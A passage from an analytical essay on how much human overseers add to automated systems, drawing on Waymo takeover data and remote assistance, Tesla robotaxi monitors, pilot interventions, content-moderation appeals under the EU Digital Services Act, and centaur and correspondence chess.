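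The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind drives through it. In reality, the driver behind would probably have braked too.

The study covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained test drivers, plus 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020. Its figures therefore describe software that Waymo has long since replaced.

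In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulated car touched nothing. In 27 cases, the replay predicted a contact that the takeover had avoided. The real cars had 20 contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Two of these 20 came after a takeover and would have been moderately worse without it, so Schwall and colleagues count them as predicted contacts. That gives 29 predicted contacts and 18 actual ones. One of the 18 involved a driverless car.

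| Type of contact | Avoided or made milder by a takeover | Other actual contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 14 | 1 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 1 |
| Rear-end | 2 | 14 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 2 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 1 | 0 |

Test drivers' success depended heavily on the type of collision, so an overall catch rate would be misleading. They avoided or softened 27 of 31 contacts that weren't rear-end collisions, but only 2 of the 15 rear-end collisions involving cars with a test driver. In nearly all of those 15, someone else ran into the back of the Waymo car, often while it was stationary, and a test driver can do little about that.

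None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag, and five of those were predicted. In one of those five, a car was coming the wrong way down the road at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. This prediction depends on the engineers' assumption that the other driver was too drunk or tired to swerve.

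### How a tiny precision can go with a positive contribution

If 29 contacts made up less than 0.1% of disengagements, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Override precision was therefore below 0.1%, far lower than for any of the doctors or judges described earlier.

This is less damning than it sounds, because Schwall and colleagues count every occasion on which automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of these were related to safety. An unnecessary takeover also usually does no harm, since the person just drives for a while, whereas detaining a defendant who would have behaved well always does serious harm.

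There were so many takeovers, though, that if one in 1,000 had led to a contact, the harm would have roughly cancelled out the benefit. Schwall and colleagues don't say how many contacts the takeovers caused, but cars with test drivers had 17 contacts in total, apart from the two that a takeover made milder. Even if takeovers had caused all 17, the drivers would still have prevented ten more contacts than they caused. Takeovers probably caused far fewer than 17, because in 13 of those contacts another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

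The worst case has two weak points. The data might leave out a collision that happened a minute after a takeover, while the person was still driving. And some of the 27 predicted contacts might not have happened even without a takeover, although the drivers would still have added safety overall if 18 of the predictions were right.

The simulator can be wrong in either direction. It gives each road user a single reaction, whereas a real driver might have been looking at a phone. It also ignores any collision after the first. Later driverless driving provides a rough check. In the replay, the cars would have had 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles without test drivers, or about 7.5 per million. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts in Waymo's first million driverless miles, with no reported injuries. That is well over twice the predicted rate,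 so the replay may have missed some contacts. But the driverless cars ran later, with different software, and Waymo had expanded into California by then, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Waymo's results also don't apply to ordinary owners supervising their own cars. The company chose test drivers with good records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

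### How much is left for a test driver to prevent?

Waymo's cars now drive mostly without anyone at the wheel. According to Waymo, by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles this way, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had on similar roads. IIHS independently found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on few crashes.

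These figures compare a driverless car with an ordinary driver, so they can't show whether adding a test driver would make the car safer. But they show how little serious harm is left to prevent. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, or 55 crashes, which leaves about three in 271 million miles. Test drivers who prevented all three would still do more harm than good if their takeovers caused more than one serious crash per 90 million miles. Testing over 6.1 million miles is not enough to rule out such a low rate.

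Minor injuries leave more room for improvement, with about 180 crashes over the same distance. But nearly half were front-to-rear collisions, which the 2019 test drivers could rarely prevent.

The most direct test would compare the crash rates of Waymo cars with and without a person supervising. IIHS found 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 64 in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. But companies don't have to tell the federal regulator how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. Waymo volunteers only its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for supervised driving.

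### When a remote worker gives the wrong answer

Driverless cars can still get help from people. A remote assistant provides information the car's software requests or suggests what the car should do next, but the car still does the driving. A remote driver controls the car directly.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety board, describes one such exchange involving an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus doing this, and the Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

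The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without a crash.

The car probably would have kept waiting without the assistant's answer, which would make that answer a break, but this isn't certain. Austin's school district had reported several other incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and in December 2025 Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

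Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. Seeing those four pass may have made the assistant more inclined to think it was safe to go, although the NTSB doesn't say what the assistant could see.

We can't tell from one mistake how often remote assistants are wrong. We would need to know how many questions they answered and how many of those answers were wrong. Waymo could find this out fairly easily for questions like this one. The recording shows whether a bus's lights were flashing, whatever the assistant answered, so reviewers could check a random sample of answers without running into the selective labels problem.

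The company would need to report the two kinds of mistake separately, because wrongly saying that the signals are active causes a short delay, while wrongly saying that they aren't could kill a child. Over 10,000 stops for buses that are loading children, even a 1% error rate would send 100 cars past them. Having a second person confirm any answer that would let a car pass a school bus might therefore be worthwhile, even if more cars wait unnecessarily.

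California's new reports won't provide the missing error rate either. They cover stuck cars that a person has to drive away because remote advice failed to get them moving. Bad advice that keeps a car moving may go unrecorded unless there is a crash or a police officer sees the violation. The DMV also dropped a plan to issue individual permits to remote assistants, partly because the car keeps control of the driving, but in Austin the car kept control throughout and still did the wrong thing on a person's advice.

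Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly paper says that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. An average error rate measured on ordinary days wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the failures happened during a single power cut.

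### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla has run robotaxis with and without a human observer on board, which looks like a natural experiment. The service started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). By July 2026, Tesla was reporting more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026).

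That is too little driving to prove much. If "notable" means a crash that injures someone, the human benchmark on Waymo's safety page implies about 1.4 such crashes over the same distance. An average human driver would therefore have roughly a one-in-four chance of driving that far without one. A narrower definition would make a clean record even less surprising.

Four months later, Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built driverless taxi. That looked much worse than the earlier news, but a crash can be anything from a scrape to a death, and eight could be a high or a low rate depending on how far the cars drove.

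Even with complete mileage data, comparing cars with and without monitors could mislead. Tesla would presumably remove monitors first where its cars performed best, which would make the unmonitored cars look safer even if monitors helped. The monitored miles also came earlier, with older software, and the Cybercab is a different vehicle from the Model Ys that Tesla started with. A fair test would assign monitors at random to cars of the same model, running the same software on the same streets.

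Crash reports are also a biased record of what remote operators do. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, points to five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal reports. An operator who prevents a crash doesn't appear in a crash report, so these reports can include only interventions that failed, came too late or made things worse.

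### Pilots' corrections and one fatal response

Aviation has long had the same bias. Investigators examine accidents closely and often find human error, but when a pilot notices a problem and fixes it, there is usually no report. NASA's Jon Holbrook and colleagues made this argument in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), citing observations of routine flights in which crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five.

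Those flights show that pilots do a lot of corrective work that accident statistics miss, but not how many accidents that work prevented. Many malfunctions are minor, and some would have been harmless even if the crew had ignored them, so counting every malfunction as a rescue would be as misleading as counting every disengagement as a near miss.

Pilots can also turn a manageable problem into a disaster. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. If the pilots had held the aircraft roughly level and left the engine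 power alone, it would probably have kept flying.

The crew's response made the situation much worse, but the accident doesn't show that the autopilot would have done better alone. The autopilot had already switched itself off because its airspeed readings had become unreliable. To judge what the pilots added, we would have to compare them with a system that could fly safely through the same failure, and this one was designed to hand control to the pilots instead.

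## What do successful appeals say about content moderation?

When a social media platform wrongly deletes a post, the author can usually appeal, which gives the platform a possible error to check. Since the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gave users a right to challenge moderation decisions, they have appealed 165 million through the platforms' own complaint systems. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of these. The error rate among all decisions could be much lower or higher, because users appeal only some of them.

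### From removal to appeal

Software makes most first decisions about content moderation. Between July and September 2025, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide, 186.6 million of them automatically, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Users who object can appeal to the platform, and in the EU qualified staff must take part in the appeal decision.

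An author whose appeal fails can go to an outside body. The DSA provides for certified dispute bodies, but platforms can reject their decisions. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds. Meta has committed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts.

In an appeal, the overseer is whoever reviews it. Restoring a harmless post is a rescue, and restoring a harmful one is a break. Reviewers see only the removals that users appeal, so their catch rate depends on who appeals as well as on their own judgement.

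Appeals can also bring in information that the software lacked. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hateful-conduct rules. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* notes that 80% of the users who appealed used a new option to add context, for example that a post was satire.

### One success rate, two very different systems

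Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and their reviewers are always right. On each platform, authors appeal 30,000 removals and reviewers restore 15,000 posts. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 500,000 (50%) |
| Wronged authors who appeal | 15,000 (75%) | 15,000 (3%) |
| Rule-breakers who appeal | 15,000 (1.5%) | 15,000 (3%) |
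| Share of removals appealed | 3% | 3% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 3% |

On platform A, most people who break the rules know it and don't appeal. On platform B, people whose content was wrongly removed are no more likely to appeal than people whose content was rightly removed, so the appeals are like a random sample of removals. The public statistics would be identical, even though platform B makes 25 times as many mistakes and corrects hardly any of them.

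If *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *s* is the share of appeals that succeed, and wronged authors are *k* times as likely to appeal as rule-breakers, then

**e/(1 − e) = s/(1 − s) ÷ k**

With a 50% success rate, the error rate is 50% if k is 1 and 2% if k is 49. Without an estimate of k, we know only that at least 15,000 of the million removals were wrong and at least 15,000 were right.

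Platforms can change k without changing how accurately they moderate. A harsher penalty gives everyone more reason to appeal, including people who know they broke the rules. A confusing appeal form may deter all but the most determined users. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

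### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

YouTube's software normally flags videos for people to check, and each quarter reviewers clear millions that don't break the rules. When Covid-19 sent many reviewers home in 2020, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove more videos by itself. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing the software would delete some harmless videos.

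TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* give the counts from YouTube's enforcement reports. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
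| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals doubled and reinstatements quadrupled, which fits YouTube's statement that its software was sometimes less accurate than human review. But we can't conclude that the error rate doubled or reached 50%.

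The incentive to appeal changed when YouTube stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can cost someone their channel, for most videos removed without human review. Unsuccessful appeals fell from 2.2% of removals to 1.4%. This could mean that a smaller share of the removals were correct, or that fewer rule-breakers appealed because they had no strike to fight.

YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, and in June 2020 it stopped counting appeals about other actions, such as age restrictions. The two quarters may therefore not be fully comparable.

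YouTube also lowered its software's threshold for removing videos, which makes it even harder to work out what the absent reviewers would have contributed. Removals of suspected violent extremism and content that might harm children more than tripled. Some of the extra mistakes came from losing the reviewers and some from the lower threshold. The lower threshold presumably also caught more harmful videos, which appeal statistics don't count.

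### Complaints to platforms in the EU

Platforms now use a standard format to report EU complaints. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with disclosed outcomes. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and didn't disclose their outcomes.

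Reversal rates differ so much between platforms that it is hard to accept Maynard's description of them as the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions users complained about, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", far more than any other platform, so its low reversal rate may be due more to baseless complaints than to accurate moderation.

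TikTok's figures show how far a reversal rate can be from an error rate. The trade site Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the EU. If the complaints concerned the same kind of decision, an error rate of 2.4% and a reversal rate of 46.2% would mean that wronged users were about 35 times as likely to complain as rule-breakers.

That is possible, but it depends largely on how TikTok chose which decisions to check. A random sample would give a fair estimate. If TikTok mainly rechecked decisions that users had disputed, or counted every undisputed decision as correct, the 97.6% would measure something quite different. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.95 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, or about 4.4% of the number it removed. If its reviewers were right to reinstate them, this suggests that at least about 4.4% of its removals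 were mistakes.

### Checking a random sample

To avoid depending on who appeals, Meta samples the posts it removes and has people judge them again. The samples so far cover most of its enforcement actions. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures at around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

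Meta also points out that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. This is consistent with about one in ten removals being wrong, which is the relevant figure for judging the removals, because people post far more than Meta removes. The one-in-1,000 figure is relevant to users who want to know how likely their next post is to be removed by mistake.

In Maynard's tally, Facebook and Instagram reversed their decisions in 30% to 40% of EU complaints. Combined with the audits, that suggests wronged users are three to six times as likely to complain as rule-breakers. The estimate is rough because the audits are worldwide and the complaints also cover suspended accounts and posts that Meta refused to remove.

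### Winning because the platform didn't respond

Very few users take their disputes to an outside body. In the second half of 2025, these bodies decided 7,770 cases about the largest platforms, 85.5% of them against the platform. Maynard suggests that only strong cases may get that far, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently. But users probably won many of these cases for reasons unrelated to the merits.

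Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates the two. The centre, a certified body based in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour. From April 2025 to March 2026, its decisions were as follows.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
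| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| For the user by default | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of all cases but only 59% of those the centre reviewed. The 59% combines very different disputes. The centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of nearly 600 cases about removed posts, 63% of more than 2,100 about posts left up, and 35% of fewer than 150 about suspended accounts.

The growth of default decisions could easily be mistaken for a collapse in the quality of moderation. The European Commission reports that dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The 85.5% for the second half covers more platforms and follows the centre's decision in June 2025 to accept disputes about suspended accounts, for which platforms rarely send the content.

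A default doesn't show that the platform was wrong. In some cases, platforms say they can't find the content. YouTube initially sent nothing, and told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since agreed on how to share data. The cases the centre does review may not be typical, because it can usually review only what platforms choose to send.

An appeal that succeeds on the merits often changes nothing. The centre issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups about posts that platforms had left up, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The other decisions may have been right, but they did not change what the platforms did.

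### The Oversight Board's tiny sample

Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's rulings, but the Board hears very few cases. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta looked at the post again after the Board selected the case and reversed its own decision, so these reversals aren't defaults.

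The Board chooses cases partly for the issues they raise, such as elections in 2024, so the share it overturns doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong. A single case can still reveal an error that affects many posts. After a reviewer wrongly judged that a cartoon about police violence in Colombia broke the rules, Meta added it to a bank of images that its software removes automatically. The Board warns that such a mistake can affect thousands or even millions of posts. Correcting the bank would fix the error for all of them, including those whose authors never appealed.

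### Harmful posts that stay up

When a platform wrongly leaves a harmful post up, an appeal can correct the mistake only if somebody notices the post, reports it, learns that the platform rejected the report, and then appeals. Few people do all of this. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 such appeals at its blogging site Tumblr in the second half of 2025, but 144 of them didn't contest an earlier decision. Of the other nine, eight failed and one succeeded. Tumblr almost certainly missed more harmful posts than the one corrected on appeal.

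The Slovak campaign group digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others, and the centre found that 84% of those it reviewed broke the platforms' rules. But digiQ picked posts it thought were hateful, so the figure doesn't measure how often platforms miss hate speech.

Meta also estimates the share of all content views that go to posts that break its rules. On Facebook, it put violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of views in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 0.15% at the end of 2025, and attributed the rise to real-world events. We can't combine these estimates with the audit figures above to calculate a net contribution, because the audit figures are shares of removals, not views.

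The two figures need to be read together because a platform that stopped removing doubtful posts would probably face fewer successful appeals and score better in audits of its removals, while leaving more harmful posts up.

### Is the appeal reviewer right?

An appeal counts as successful when a reviewer restores the post, whether or not that was the right decision. If the post was harmful, its author has no reason to complain, and the reviewer's error is recorded as a corrected mistake.

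Moderators make mistakes. Three of them reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, and Meta still left it up. The Oversight Board found that the video broke four rules and exposed the men to immediate harm.

Random audits depend on human judgement too. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes misjudge the sampled posts. Two people may judge the same post, with a third to settle disagreements, but Meta doesn't say how often they disagree. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove their judgements correct, just as agreement between the pharmacists who judged medication overrides didn't prove theirs correct.

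Changes in how reviewers work can also look like changes in the content. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that included adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. The results of an audit of removals could shift for the same reason, even if moderation didn't change.

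For some kinds of content, people may now be less accurate than the software they are correcting. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, and cut mistakes by over 60%. Meta is moving work from people to these systems, so it has an interest in the result. But if the result is accurate, a human reviewer who restores a post the software removed as sexual solicitation is more likely than before to be undoing a correct decision. Meta could measure how often this happens by having new reviewers judge a random sample of successful and unsuccessful appeals without seeing the earlier verdicts.

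## What became of the human's contribution to computer-assisted chess?

In centaur chess, a person consults chess programs, called engines, and decides which move to play. A person who rejects the engine's first choice is overriding it. Engines have outplayed the best humans since around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The history of centaur chess therefore shows what happens to an overseer's contribution as a superior machine keeps improving.

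### From Kasparov to ZackS

In June 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both players using computers. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Elite players dominated the later León events. According to *The Rise and Fall*, Viswanathan Anand won from 1999 to 2001 and Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

Centaurs became famous for a result in a 2005 online "Freestyle" tournament, which allowed any kind of help. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that the winners, playing as ZackS, were two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and four engines. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his colleague, who was rated above 2600 and also had computers. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" (quoted in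 *AI in Chess*, 2026), and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The tournament didn't test this, because teams chose their own hardware, engines and opening preparation, and divided their time as they liked. A better process was only one possible reason for winning. Nobody entered ZackS's three computers without the two amateurs for comparison. The final was also close, at 2.5–1.5. A four-game match produces a winner 73% of the time even if the two teams are equally strong and draw half their games.

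### Did Freestyle teams play better moves?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, compared the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. His main comparison covered 850 performances from the eight Freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by engines in other events from the same years. Each performance included at least 100 moves. Regan checked the moves with Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine stronger than those the players had used.

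Freestyle entrants did much better when ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, taking 42 of the top 50 places and 85 of the top 100. An even split would have given them about half. But when Regan ranked the performances by how much the moves worsened a player's position in Stockfish's evaluation, Freestyle entrants took slightly less than half of the top places.

The second measure is closer to what we want to know, because a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good. A team that plays whatever several engines agree on will probably match another engine more often, even if its moves are no better. Games involving people also tend to produce positions with fewer reasonable moves, which makes matching easier.

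The comparison may be unfair to the Freestyle teams, though. The engines with the smallest errors played test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. The Freestyle tournaments also admitted engines playing alone, so the 850 performances weren't all by centaurs. Stockfish spent less time on each move than the players did, so it may have marked some good moves as errors. The study suggests that centaurs were at least competitive with engines, but not that people improved the engines' moves.

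### Centaurs against engines in 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 provides a more direct comparison. Thirty invited players each played all the others, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. In every round they could play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. The tournament director, Arno Nickel, published the results after 18 of the 29 rounds in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). He counted 96 games between centaurs and engines, of which centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13.

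That is 55.7% of the points, but centaurs had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% with an equal split of colours. If the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in eight.

The centaurs' lead also depended on which engine they faced.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses |
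|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic (private engine) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, which ran on some of the most powerful computers in the event. Some of their success against the other engines may therefore have come from better hardware.

Some also came from studying the opponent. An engine playing automatically is predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, the eventual runner-up, saw another player beat one automatic entrant's French Defence, an opening for Black, and used what he saw to prepare his own game against it. Alcala did contribute, but by exploiting another machine's weakness rather than by correcting his own machine's mistakes. The "engine" side had human help too, since people had prepared the openings that their engines played.

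The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a centaur team, Anson Williams and his helpers, won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games. The win is weak evidence that the humans contributed, because centaurs made up about 83% of the field and one would probably have won even if people had added nothing.

### How people helped and how they got in the way

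Nickel describes how a person could improve on an engine. When different engines recommended different moves, the person knew to look harder at that position. They could give it more time, or enter the next few moves and have the engine search from there. They could also choose between moves that the engine rated equally, using their knowledge of which kinds of position tend to be easier to win.

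But the person also slowed the engine down. An engine playing alone keeps calculating during its opponent's turn and can answer at once if it has predicted the move. In a centaur, the person has to read the analysis, decide and enter the move by hand. They can also misread an evaluation or click on the wrong square.

One game from the tournament shows how hard it was to know when to keep analysing a position. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it as roughly a draw. He trusted them and exchanged pieces, which led to a drawn ending. His opponent had noticed the strength of the check while Günes was thinking, because the engine Komodo was examining it. In later tests on an ordinary computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win and Houdini took 80 minutes to show the first sign of an advantage. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on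 the move. He needed to know which engine to trust, or to realise that the position needed more time.

In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen explains why these opportunities shrink as engines improve. A person has to look deeper to find serious disagreements between engines, and has more trouble telling which one to trust because each has fewer recognisable weaknesses. Cowen reports a view among players that people might already have stopped adding value in 90-minute games but still helped when they had about a day per move. In games of a minute or less, they had been no help for some time.

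### The 2017 tournament

By 2017, about 89% of games in a similar tournament with a $20,000 prize fund were draws. A participant using the name Ozymandias posted performance estimates in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds, an automatic entry called Zor had scored 57.5% and the best centaurs about 55%. Centaurs as a whole had scored 49%, although the tournament paired players with similar scores, which pushes all results towards 50%.

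Zor's lead doesn't show that engines had overtaken centaurs. It had faced two unusually weak opponents, and one of them repeated a losing line that another player had already tried against it.

Ozymandias left out games decided by disconnections and counted some games decided by blunders, mostly mouse slips, as draws. That makes sense for comparing the quality of players' analysis, but it hides some of the harm a human operator can do, such as accidentally clicking on a bad move after the engine has picked a good one. To measure what people add, we would have to keep the original results of those games.

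The participants disagreed about whether people still helped. Patrik Schoupal, one of the most successful centaurs, wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that "no longer a human is able to improve or suggest anything" that engines don't already see. Earlier in the discussion, Jef Kaan, a correspondence player, argued that Stockfish still had positional weaknesses. At critical moments he compared other engines' evaluations and chose an aggressive move that fitted his intuition. Ozymandias thought centaurs were still better, but by so little that choosing to play as one had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

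### Correspondence chess

People should have the best chance of adding something in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. But an undated ICCF article, *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, mentions that Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, lost overall to six engines despite having computers to help him.

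World championship finals have become steadily harder to win. The figures up to the 32nd final come from the CCLA, an American correspondence chess club, and those for the 33rd come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
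| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

Even these figures overstate how often one player beats another. In the 32nd final, one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games, which leaves at most four decisive games among the other 16 players. In the 33rd, 126 games were drawn, and the only ten wins were awarded because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. They went to the ten players who had unfinished games against him, and those ten shared the title. The other six players drew all their games, including the ones they had finished against Dronov before he died.

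The organisers of the 34th final could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part, and started with 15. By August 2026, just over half of the games had finished, all in draws, according to Tani (2026).

Critics see these finals as engines playing one another through human intermediaries. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) described the contest as "17 SF versions playing", meaning 17 copies of Stockfish. Another contributor, Uri Blass, expected that the only win might come from somebody copying an engine's move incorrectly. Jon Edwards, who won the previous final, the 32nd, with two wins, says one of them resulted from a clerical error.

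Yet Edwards also makes the best case that people can still contribute. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes earlier games he won with ideas beyond the engines' "horizon", or how far ahead they could search. In one, engines favoured castling because it led to an ending with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the opponent could block that ending and draw, so he moved a rook instead and won.

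Edwards thinks that engines using neural networks have closed off most such chances. Slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked may still offer some. He tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov, where he planned to lure a black pawn forward until Black's position became indefensible. After 37 moves of preparation, the pawn had begun to advance. But Edwards calculated that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

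### What a draw can hide

Edwards may have understood that position better than his engines did, but the result would have been the same if he had understood it worse. When almost every game is a draw, a slightly better player gets much the same results as a slightly worse one, which is known as a ceiling effect.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. A player can then win only if the opponent makes a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one. An overseer might improve or weaken dozens of moves without affecting the result.

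Suppose an engine playing alone makes a losing mistake in one game out of 100, and a careful person catches half of them without adding any. That person would save half a point every 200 games. Each player in a 17-person final plays 16 games, so the benefit would appear about once in 12 finals, and recent finals have taken two or three years each. One copying error every 200 games would cancel the benefit.

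Judging by the draws, the errors that people missed or introduced must rarely have lost a game. If each game in the 33rd final had had more than about a 2.4% chance of ending in a win, a run of 126 draws would have been very unusual. But we can't tell from the draws how many losing moves the players prevented, because no engine played in the final by itself. Schoupal's view that engines can draw without help suggests the number is small, though the finals can't confirm it.

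Starting games from unbalanced positions would give more information, because a small mistake there is more likely to change the result. Contributors to another of Uski's threads, *ICCF tries to value draws*, mention an ICCF trial with prescribed openings of the kind used in engine tournaments. To measure the human contribution, organisers would also have to enter the same engines on the same hardware without a human choosing the moves, and have each side play both colours from every position.

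### Finding the moves where a person would help

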